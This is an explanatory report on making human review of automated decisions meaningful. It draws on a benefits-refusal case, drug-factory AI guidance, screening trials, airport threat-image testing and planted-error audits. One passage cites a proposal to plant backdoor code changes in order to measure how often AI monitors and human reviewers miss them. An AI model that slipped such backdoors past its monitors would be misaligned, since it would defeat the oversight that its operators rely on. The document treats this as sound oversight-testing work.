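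| Reviewer's authority | Not decided in SCHUFA | Must be able to change the decision | Must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output |
| Reviewer's competence | Relevant in the Uber case | Must understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Deployer must assign competent, trained people |
| Attention to the individual case | Must be more than symbolic | Expected for every decision | Required only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
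| Timing | Not decided in either case | Before the decision is applied | While the system is in use |
| Proof of the person's role | Uber had to show what its staff contributed | Organisation should keep a record | Automatic logs, which usually needn't name the reviewer |

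## Designing checkpoints that stay visible

European and British law lists what a reviewer must be able to do, but each organisation must decide where in the process to put the reviewer and what to show them. The office that refused Martin's disability claim could start by listing every decision that affects a claimant.

### Listing the decisions

The office can identify its decisions by following twenty recent claims from receipt to payment and asking at each step whether the claim could have gone another way. This is more reliable than using an existing process map, because these maps usually show tasks such as "check attendance", and one task can contain several decisions. Someone should also read the software's settings, because time limits, score thresholds and queue order can settle cases without appearing on anyone's screen. The office then records the law or policy behind each decision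 and whether the decision needs judgement.

The table does this for the part of the process that failed Martin. The legal rules are in the Social Security (Personal Independence Payment) Regulations 2013.

| Decision | Basis | Needs judgement? | Who or what should settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Martin get enough notice of the consultation? | Regulation 9: seven days in writing, unless he agreed to less | No | Software |
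| Did he miss it? | Regulation 9 | Rarely, but the record may be wrong | Software, after searching the phone log for a cancellation |
| Did he have a good reason? | Regulations 9 and 10: his health and any disability count | Yes | Decision maker |
| Does the claim fail? | Regulation 9: it must, if he had no good reason | No | Software, once the decision maker has recorded a finding |
| How long should the office wait for his explanation? | Office policy | Yes, but once for everybody | A named manager |

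The draft refusal on Patel's screen combined three questions: whether Martin had missed the consultation, whether he had a good reason, and whether his claim should fail. Patel answered them all with one click. Only the question about a good reason needs a person to decide it every time, so the office should put its checkpoint there.

A full list for a real benefit could run to hundreds of rows. Most won't need a checkpoint, but the office can only know that after someone has looked at them.

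### Placing the checkpoint and building its screen

A checkpoint should come before any effect that is hard to undo. For Martin, that means before the refusal rather than at the appeal. In a drug factory, it means before the batch leaves the building.

An AI agent that works in several steps can pause once, before anything takes effect, and ask one question that covers all the steps, such as "Should this claimant lose their award because they have moved in with a partner?"

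The checkpoint also needs its own screen, headed by the legal question the official must answer. "Did Martin have a good reason for missing his consultation?" has at least three answers: yes, no, and "we need to ask him". A heading such as "Approve this refusal?" suggests that the official's job is to check a letter. The evidence should come first, including the phone log itself, and the software shouldn't select an answer in advance.

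Approving and overriding should take the official about the same effort. In the earlier example, approving took two minutes and overriding took twenty, mostly because of a phone call. The office can't shorten the call, but it could let the official send the case with one click to a colleague who rings claimants, and count the case towards the official's daily target straight away. Both decisions should require an equally short reason.

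An official who is behind could then send every difficult case to the callers. But somebody would notice the callers' queue growing, whereas nobody notices when an official approves cases without reading them.

### Keeping the list up to date

The office should review its list whenever the law, the model or a threshold changes. Australia's benefit cancellations became unlawful although the software had not changed, so a change in the law has to trigger a review even if no one plans to change the system. The legal basis column is mainly there to support these reviews. If Parliament amends regulation 9, staff can search the list for that regulation and find every step that depends on it.

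To test a new threshold, the office can rerun last month's cases and count how many would no longer reach a person. The same check is worth running when the office adds a source of data or when the number of claims jumps, because a jump can turn a working checkpoint into a formality.

No single employee is likely to spot all these changes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into at least three layers in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, using a hospital as an example. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for falling accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can require retraining. Patel can't see from one file that the booking software loses calls, and a lawyer who knows that regulation 9 has changed may not know which software relies on it. The list therefore needs one owner, who must hear from all of them before approving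 a change.

### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug factories

Annex 22, the planned EU guidance on AI in drug manufacture, shows how a regulator might write some of this down. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) still called it a draft in August. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) plans to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*.

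If a manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, the PIC/S draft requires it to define the operator's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and performance "like any other manual process". Someone may also have to check every output by a set procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer has tested the model.

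It is sensible to treat the operator as a part of the process that can fail. It is harder to defend letting a manufacturer test a model less because someone will check its outputs, given how many errors reviewers miss. The monitoring requirement makes up for the reduced testing only if the manufacturer measures how many wrong outputs the operator catches, rather than whether the operator attended a course.

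Under the draft, a model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well the old process worked. Before buying any software, Martin's office would have needed to find out how often its officials wrongly refused people, and I doubt many offices have that number.

The draft advises manufacturers to consider letting a model return "undecided" instead of guessing when its confidence in an answer is very low. This creates a natural checkpoint, but only for uncertainty that the model can detect. The booking software would have returned "no contact" without any sign of uncertainty.

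The draft also puts the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control. This includes changes to physical objects, so a factory whose camera inspects glass vials may have to retest the model if it buys vials from a new supplier. A manufacturer that decides not to retest must justify the decision.

The draft excludes generative AI because it requires models for critical tasks to stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. EMA is reconsidering that exclusion. In *Good manufacturing practice*, its notice for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, the agency asks experts how much human review a factory would still need if it put guardrails (automatic limits on what a model can do) around generative AI. It also asks whether some critical decisions would remain unsafe under any combination of guardrails and oversight.

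### Deciding before the answer appears

A well-placed checkpoint doesn't help if the reviewer follows the software anyway. Researchers have tried several ways to make people think first, which they call "cognitive forcing".

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 199 people recruited online changed the ingredients of meals to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't.

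Professionals may react differently from online workers choosing ingredients. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it and took no longer overall. However, they disagreed more with its correct advice as well as its wrong advice, and found the tool less useful.

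So deciding before seeing the software's advice makes people more independent, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at telling good advice from bad. It is a good approach where a wrong refusal does much more harm than a slow one, but a poor approach where the software is far more accurate than its reviewers.

Holmberg and colleagues point to another limit. Someone who decides first still has to work backwards to make sense of the system's answer, and may now be anchored to their own first guess. One alternative they describe is the "reflection machine", which responds to a person's analysis with questions and never offers an answer. For Martin's claim, it might ask Patel what evidence there was that he hadn't rung. They haven't tested this, but it would at least give Patel no recommendation to copy.

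### Written reasons and explanations

The evidence for making reviewers write reasons is more indirect. In the flight simulation described earlier, people who knew they would have to justify their decisions to someone made fewer errors, but a text box that nobody reads is a much weaker prompt. Writing reasons also takes time on every case, and reviewers may resent it. One tutor in a study by Faas and colleagues wanted to rate an AI's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and to add words only where needed.

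Explanations from the system seem to take less effort than other solutions, since the software writes them. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier research, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when they make checking the answer easy compared with doing the whole task alone.

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the first effect. People judged whether reviews were positive or answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports the second effect with mazes. Solving a hard maze takes a while, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can see whether the route runs through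 a wall.

Explanations in regulated work are often more like those for the law-school questions. "Refuse: no contact before the missed consultation" is easy to read, but Patel can't check it without the phone log. An explanation that linked to the log would be closer to the drawn route. Some errors would still get through, as in Dana's refusal, where the stated fact is true but shouldn't have settled the case.

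The draft Annex 22 instead uses explanations during testing. The system records which features of the data led to each result, and people review these before they approve the model. A tester who finds that a model rejects vials because of a shadow on the conveyor belt is more likely to get the problem fixed than an operator who sees the same explanation late in the afternoon with hundreds of vials left to inspect.

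### A second reader for the cases that need one

Breast screening offers the best evidence on second readers, because many European programmes have long had two radiologists read every mammogram. A 2008 review by Taylor and Potts found that double reading, with a procedure for settling disagreements, detected modestly more cancers than single reading and called back fewer healthy women. However, double reading takes twice as much reading time.

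A Swedish trial then tested whether every mammogram needed two readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported the first results in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading Versus Standard Double Reading*. In one group of about 40,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those scoring 10, and one radiologist generally read the rest. Another group of about 40,000 women had the usual two readers.

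| | AI and tiered reading | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading, and the programme found more cancer. The trial can't show how much of this came from the tiers, because the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. But it is much stronger evidence than an online experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned real patients.

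Martin's office could use tiers too. Its official has seven hours for 160 cases, or a little over two and a half minutes each. If 120 are recommended awards and each gets a thirty-second check, they take an hour, which leaves nine minutes for each of the 40 refusals. That's long enough to read a medical letter, though not always to ring the claimant.

Dana's lender sorted its files into tiers by credit score, which hid the errors the software made with the highest confidence. The office can avoid this by sorting cases by how much harm a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to reverse. It should also send a random sample of the low-risk cases for full review, to find errors it would otherwise miss. Even a wrongly awarded benefit can do harm, because the office may demand the money back from someone who has already spent it.

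Unlike most offices, breast screening also lets the second reader look at the original image without knowing what the first one thought. If a second official sees Patel's decision and the same draft refusal, the second opinion is not fully independent.

### Six changes to a reviewing screen

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, but reviewers have to do the job for years. In a three-month study, Faas and colleagues found that their eight tutors considered reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations repetitive, and then tested whether a better interface would help.

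The assistant served 159 students, who produced 2,493 interactions during the course, far more than the tutors could have read as they happened. After a workshop halfway through, the researchers changed the interface, and the tutors used the new version from week nine. It let them:

- filter conversations, for example by length
- save a conversation for later
- share one with the other tutors
- send the student a message
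- receive comments on their own feedback

For the sixth change, the researchers used the tutors' feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions so that it kept its explanations short and gave away less in its hints.

Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. Ratings for mastery, which includes understanding the task and knowing how well they are doing it, rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. But seven rated the work as equally or less connected to other people than before, even though they had praised the sharing page for creating a sense of community. The researchers suspect that the page made the tutors notice what the job lacked.

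Two problems remained that no screen design could fix. The tutors still couldn't tell whether their feedback mattered, because the assistant changed only once. They also didn't know what they were aiming for. One tutor realised they had called something a problem in one conversation and its opposite a problem in the next. Nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues argue that someone responsible for the assistant must decide this, because otherwise the choice falls to whoever is reviewing.

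A benefits office can have the same problem. If one official thinks a sick child is a good reason for missing a consultation and another doesn't, redesigning the screen won't resolve the disagreement. The office needs guidance on what counts as a good reason, and officials need to hear what happened to the claims they sent back.

The tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, at the busy end of term, and there was no comparison group. The researchers also studied how the work felt rather than how many bad answers the tutors caught, so a checkpoint that was more pleasant to use could still be poor at catching them.

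### A second AI system as the checker

If people get bored, another AI system could do the checking. Liu and Gao tested something close to this with language models that look for security flaws in computer code. They gave each model a piece of code along with notes from an analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it. They made some of the notes false, either by listing a safety check that the code didn't contain (a false assurance) or by listing a check as missing when it was there (a false alarm).

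The models responded differently to false assurances and false alarms in the notes. Deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true, but only 64% when they contained false assurances. With false alarms, it correctly cleared 79% of the repaired code, up from 67% with true notes, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the check and find it. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%.

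In a follow-up, six of seven other models showed the same pattern, with false assurances pulling verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms did. There were exceptions, including a model that called nearly everything flawed and didn't respond to either kind of note.

During an ordinary audit, deepseek-chat often didn't check assurances, but this wasn't mainly due to a lack of ability. When asked to check each note separately, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms.

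A warning in the instructions that presented assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% at first, but on new code the gain shrank to seven percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. A separate checking step did better. One call to the model checked each note against the code, and a second call made the judgement using a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs of flawed and repaired code, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For another model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

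These percentages may not carry over from computer code to benefit claims, but the study suggests that an AI checker needs a separate task for every reassuring statement it receives, such as "identity confirmed" or "all evidence considered".

A checkpoint also needs the original evidence. A second AI system reading Martin's file might well look for a phone call, but it wouldn't find one because the booking software never recorded it. Two systems that read the same faulty file are likely to make the same mistake.

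Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, rejects AI checkers on principle where a person remains accountable. He argues that a checker that is only probably right needs checking too, and that a person who approves its results without checking them certifies something nobody has reviewed. This seems too strict. People test laboratory instruments on samples with known contents, then rely on them even though they are only probably right. An office could test an AI checker the same way. But he's right that the second system doesn't replace the person in law, because a decision to refuse Martin is still automated when two programs agree on it.

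### When reviewers work around the checkpoint

Extra steps may not make people think, as anyone who has clicked through a cookie banner knows. An official who must decide before seeing the recommendation can enter "refuse" every time and change it afterwards, and one who has to wait thirty seconds can spend them looking at their phone.

Tutors in the study did use workarounds, though most were attempts to do the job better. Before the sharing page existed, tutors passed anonymised conversations to one another through private channels. One used the "save for later" button to collect cases to discuss with colleagues. Another commented on the AI's individual mistakes in messages meant for students, because the official form covered only whole conversations.

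Each of these workarounds revealed something missing from the interface, which an office would not have learned by merely banning them. For sharing, the researchers had built a proper version, which also helps privacy because an organisation can control who sees a case on its own page but not in a private chat.

Some evasion is an attempt to avoid work, and the best defence is to use friction sparingly. An official who meets a forced pause 160 times a day will learn to ignore it. If the pause appears only on refusals where the claimant has a serious health condition, it might come up five times a day. The office can also look for evasion, such as first answers that are all the same, and occasionally plant an error. If officials still evade a step that appears rarely and takes a minute, it is probably because their targets leave no time for it or because they think, perhaps rightly, that it's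 pointless.

### Controlling the system instead

Sometimes there is no checkpoint worth building. One sign is that the work is growing faster than the office can hire. Naito works out how long extra capacity lasts. If reviewers start with *s* times the capacity they need, and the workload grows by a fraction *g* each year with no further hiring, the workload catches up after

**t = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g)** years.

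A team with twice the capacity it needs and a workload growing 30% a year will reach its limit in 2.6 years. Doubling the team again adds only another 2.6 years, whereas halving the growth rate at the start would give the original team about five years in total. The model is theoretical, and Naito intends it for institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit as much as they like. But it fits one finding he cites from patent examination, that when promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid.

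A benefits office can't cap the number of people who claim. It can cap what its own software sends for approval, and it can restrict what the software is able to do without approval. Several restrictions would have protected Martin better than a more attentive Patel:

- The software may award a claim but never refuse one.
- Before any refusal for a missed consultation, it texts the claimant to ask what happened and waits a week for an answer.
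- If the booking system and the phone log disagree, it stops and reports the conflict.
- If refusals rise sharply in a day, it stops issuing them until somebody finds out why.

The text message costs almost nothing, works as well on the ten-thousandth case as on the first, and goes to the one person who certainly knows whether Martin rang. It wouldn't reach some claimants, such as those who have no phone or are in hospital, so a missing reply shouldn't lead to an automatic refusal. The official should spend the nine minutes on those cases.

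Removing the reviewer is the better choice where software can check the facts against a reliable source, the rule requires no judgment, and a mistake is easy to correct. It's also more honest than keeping a reviewer who has no time to read the files. The legal safeguards for automated decisions would still apply, so the office would need some officials who can read a file properly when a claimant contests a refusal. They would have fewer files to read, and each would come with the claimant's account of what the software got wrong.

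## Testing whether a checkpoint catches errors

Before Martin's office decides whether to keep Patel's checkpoint, redesign it or replace it with a text message, it needs to know how many wrong refusals its officials catch. An office can test this by giving reviewers cases with errors it already knows about, much as a drug factory tests a metal detector with a piece of metal before relying on it.

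### When review adds errors

Reviewers can correct a wrong output, but they can also replace a correct one with a mistake. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil. Then:

**error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

The first term counts the errors reviewers miss, and the second counts the errors they add. Review reduces errors only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

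Suppose the software handles 10,000 claims and gets 2% of them wrong. Officials catch 30% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs.

| | Number | What officials do | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | Correct 60 | 140 |
| Correct outputs | 9,800 | Spoil 98 | 98 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **238** |

The office has paid for 10,000 reviews and has 38 more mistakes than it would have had without them. Officials spoil only 1% of the correct outputs, but there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so they introduce more mistakes than they fix. With these figures, they would have to catch more than 49% of the original mistakes for review to reduce the total.

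The more accurate the software, the harder it is for review to do more good than harm. If the system were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, there would be 50 errors to catch, but officials would still wrongly change about 100 correct outputs. Review would then add more errors than it removed, even if officials caught all 50. The office could reduce *f* by having officials ring the claimant when in doubt before changing a decision, so that a false alarm leads to a phone call rather than a new mistake.

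The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the 60 corrections could outweigh the 98 new mistakes if each correction prevented about 1.6 times as much harm as each new mistake caused. This could happen if officials mostly reversed wrong refusals and their new mistakes were mostly small overpayments. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also weighs errors differently when it compares judges with a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. When the outcome is failure to appear in court, its results favour the judges if a false positive counts at least 1.63 times as much as a false negative.

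Review also takes time. If two-minute reviews of 10,000 claims removed 100 errors overall, each error removed would take 200 minutes of review. That is worth the time if a wrong decision takes more than 200 minutes to put right, which seems likely for a refusal that leads to an appeal. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a similar calculation to find the "break-even defect cost" of a tool that saves time but lets more errors through.

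Plans for automation often depend on an assumed detection rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to find wrong payments in the main US food benefit. Reviewing flagged cases alone would bring 17 jurisdictions to the target if people corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, and 21 if they corrected all of them. An agency that hasn't tested its reviewers doesn't know which result to expect.

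### What the office's existing records can show

In the example, officials override 158 of the 10,000 outputs, and 62% of those overrides make things worse. A manager who knew only the override rate of 1.6% couldn't see this, and might be reassured because the rate is close to the system's 2% error rate. The override rate would be the same if the officials had corrected 158 errors and introduced none.

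A more useful test is whether reviewers override wrong outputs more often than correct ones. Researchers could check this in Allegheny County because they could work out what the faulty child protection software should have shown. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, staff accepted for investigation 57% of the reports that the software wrongly marked as mandatory, a lower share than for all the reports it marked as mandatory. A benefits office usually doesn't know which outputs were wrong, so it can't make this comparison from its logs.

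Other records help with particular questions.

| Record | Useful for finding | Can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the file | Whether an official who had the file open was reading it |
| Agreement by reviewer | An official who approves far more than colleagues | Which of them is right |
| Reversals on appeal | Wrong decisions that got past review | How many errors nobody appealed |
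| Escalations and near misses | Faults that officials noticed | Faults that nobody noticed |

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends monitoring escalations, near misses and the quality of overrides. If an official happens to notice that a phone call was lost, the office can fix the booking software before the same fault causes someone else to lose their claim.

Comparing officials is fair only if the office allocates cases at random. An official with 160 cases a day handles about 3,200 a month, so at the average rate they would override about 50. One who overrides none is almost certainly working differently from the others, but a colleague who overrides 200 may be doing more harm. The audit toolkit in the ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log reviewers' decisions and to be able to review them again if a reviewer goes "rogue".

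The advantage of appeals is that someone outside the office decides who was right. But many errors never reach a tribunal, and some claimants win with new evidence, such as Martin's phone bill, even though the official missed nothing in the file.

### Threat images at airports

Airport security has the best-established test of whether reviewers catch errors. Real bombs almost never turn up in hand luggage, so an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 discussion of it about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

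TIP software typically adds an image of a threat to between 1% and 4% of bag scans. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, they examine the same scan again without the inserted image, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million threat image projection (TIP) tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the inserted images also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's TIP score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds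 of finding the real item.

Planted errors can therefore measure a skill that matters outside the test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, below their average score on the inserted images. A screener who catches 90% of inserted images probably catches fewer than 90% of real threats.

This airport's TIP data also left out false alarms. The system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those had too much liquid or some other minor problem. A benefits office with the same gap in its data would know *d* but not *f*. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends scoring false alarms as well, because someone who rejects everything would otherwise appear to have perfect detection.

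They combine the two rates in a standard measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

**d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

*z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. An official who catches 80% of errors but rejects 30% of correct outputs scores 1.37. One who catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs scores 1.90, so the second official is better at telling errors from correct outputs despite catching fewer errors.

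### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose Martin's office plants 50 wrong refusals and officials catch 30. The detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. In the earlier example, review helped only if officials caught more than 49% of errors, so this test is too small to show whether review helps.

| Errors caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
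| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

The office also needs a good estimate of *f*. If the test includes 200 correct outputs and officials spoil two of them, the estimate is 1%, with an interval from about 0.3% to 3.6%. If *f* were 0.3%, officials would need to catch only about 15% of the errors for review to help, but if it were 3.6%, even catching every error wouldn't be enough.

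Judging one person takes many more tests. In periods when the average TIP score was below 90%, Buser and colleagues needed about 100 tests per screener for a first indication of who performed better or worse. They recommend greater reliability if the results have consequences for the screener. The strictest standard they considered required 357 to 728 tests, depending on the period. An official who handles 160 cases a day, 2% of them planted, would reach 100 tests in about six weeks and the strictest standard in five to eleven months.

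An office can learn something sooner by pooling everyone's results. The doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* examines how time on the task affects screeners, whom EU rules limit to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. A benefits office could compare how well staff catch errors in the first and last hours of the day, or before and after it raises a daily target.

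### Planting errors without harming anyone

Unlike an inserted image of a gun, which can't hurt a passenger, a planted refusal could stop a claimant's money. The office should use invented claimants, or closed cases with the identifying details changed, and never alter a real person's open file. The software should block any letter or payment from a test file, whatever the official decides. Someone also needs to count the test files as they are added and removed, so that none ends up in the refusal figures or the next model's training data.

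The precautions depend on the work. A drug factory that puts defective vials on a production line has to account for every one before the batch leaves. A hospital shouldn't put a false finding into a current patient's record, where another doctor might act on it before anyone removes it; testing with old scans would be safer.

Planting errors also involves deceiving staff. The screeners at Buser's airport knew that TIP monitored them, but not which bags contained a test. Martin's office could likewise tell staff that it plants errors, without saying where, and explain in advance how it will use the results. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" as an option rather than a requirement. In this practice, organisations use deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful.

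Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores, while EU rules require extra training for those below a threshold. Training is a fairer first response than a penalty because a score from a short run of tests can be inaccurate. If everyone's detection rate is low, the office should look at its caseload and screens before blaming its officials.

### Why planted errors can flatter reviewers

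Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate TIP images for visual flaws. Buser and colleagues report that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Officials would likewise soon recognise test claimants if their files never contained a scanned letter or a spelling mistake.

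Reviewers can also learn to recognize the tests. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average TIP score rose over the four years, and they couldn't tell how much of the rise was real improvement and how much was familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%.

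The tests can also change how carefully people look. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, so adding test threats may improve detection. But screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no test image. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests.

An average can also hide a type of error that hardly anyone catches. If the 30 errors that officials caught included all 25 wrong dates but only 5 of 25 lost phone calls, the 60% detection rate would be a poor guide to Martin's chances. Gan and Gan point out that a test measures detection only of the kinds of error it includes, so the office should plant the kinds it most needs to catch and report the detection rate for each.

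Missing information may be especially hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed involved information that Litvak had deleted. People might do better, but Martin also lost his claim because something was missing, and a test made only of false statements wouldn't cover that kind of error.

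AI companies have a similar gap in their evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change that creates a backdoor, and measuring the share that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss. It found no comparable public test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

### Blind re-review of real decisions

Re-reviewing real cases avoids the problem of artificial errors. The office picks finished cases at random, removes the software's recommendation and the first official's decision, and asks another official to decide from the evidence.

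The sample has to include approvals as well as overrides, and awards as well as refusals. Suppose the office re-reviews 1,000 of the 10,000 claims. It should find about 20 wrong outputs, 6 of which officials had corrected, and about 10 correct outputs that they had wrongly changed. This gives a usable estimate of *f*, with an interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.9%. But with only 6 of 20 errors corrected, the detection rate, *d*, could be between about 15% and 52%. The office would do better to estimate *d* with planted errors and use re-review to estimate *e* and *f*.

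The second official can be wrong too. If they made a mistake in 1% of cases, they would report about 10 errors that didn't exist alongside the 24 real ones, so a third person should settle disagreements. The reviewers also need evidence from outside the file, such as the phone log. Without it, the office would probably count Patel's refusal of Martin's claim as correct.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording what kind of review each sampled output received, how serious any defect was and how long it took to find. Martin's office could then compare claims checked for thirty seconds with those reviewed for nine minutes. It would have to allow for differences between the cases, because refusals get the longer reviews.

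Showing that errors are rare takes a very large sample. Lijo explains that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* checks in a row without finding an error. For a rate of one in 1,000, that means about 3,000 cases, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes each. A drug manufacturer might accept that much work for a fault that could kill a patient, but a benefits office couldn't justify it for every small overpayment. Re-review does at least help the people in the sample, because the office can correct any wrong decisions it finds.

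### How VITAL treats human review

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials. The team, which includes researchers from AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and the clinical research company IQVIA, says companies should validate human review as part of the workflow, rather than call a system low-risk because a person reviews its output.

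A company therefore scores the risk before taking any credit for a reviewer:

**risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact**

Autonomy runs from 1, for looking up information, to 10, for a system that changes its own decision rules. The other three factors start at 1 and rise if mistakes are hard to undo, the system's reasoning is hard to follow or patients could be affected. An agent that compares designs for a clinical trial scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 30, which counts as "very high". It gets this score even though people approve the final design. The company can account for their approval later, when it assesses the remaining risk.

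Under VITAL, reviewers are effective only if they have enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm when they step in. Burugupalli and colleagues describe an agent that ranks hospitals as sites for a trial. If one part of the system fails to pass on a hospital's current capacity, the ranking may look plausible but be wrong. A person who sees only the ranking can't catch the omission. A company could test for this by deleting the capacity figure and checking whether the reviewer notices.

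VITAL also recommends that companies log overrides, edits and rejected recommendations, and validate a system again after important changes. Repeating the validation would matter in Martin's office, where officials who reliably caught the old software's mistakes might miss different ones in a new version.

The VITAL framework still needs testing. Its multipliers are illustrative, and when the researchers tried a narrower set, three of their four examples dropped into a lower risk category. They also had little earlier work to draw on, since only five of the 113 sources they reviewed addressed limits on autonomy and approval gates. They plan a 12- to 18-month evaluation of three to five systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. One proposed measure, the share of known failure types that validation detects, could show whether VITAL finds faulty systems. A company would still have to measure how many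 errors its own reviewers catch in daily use.
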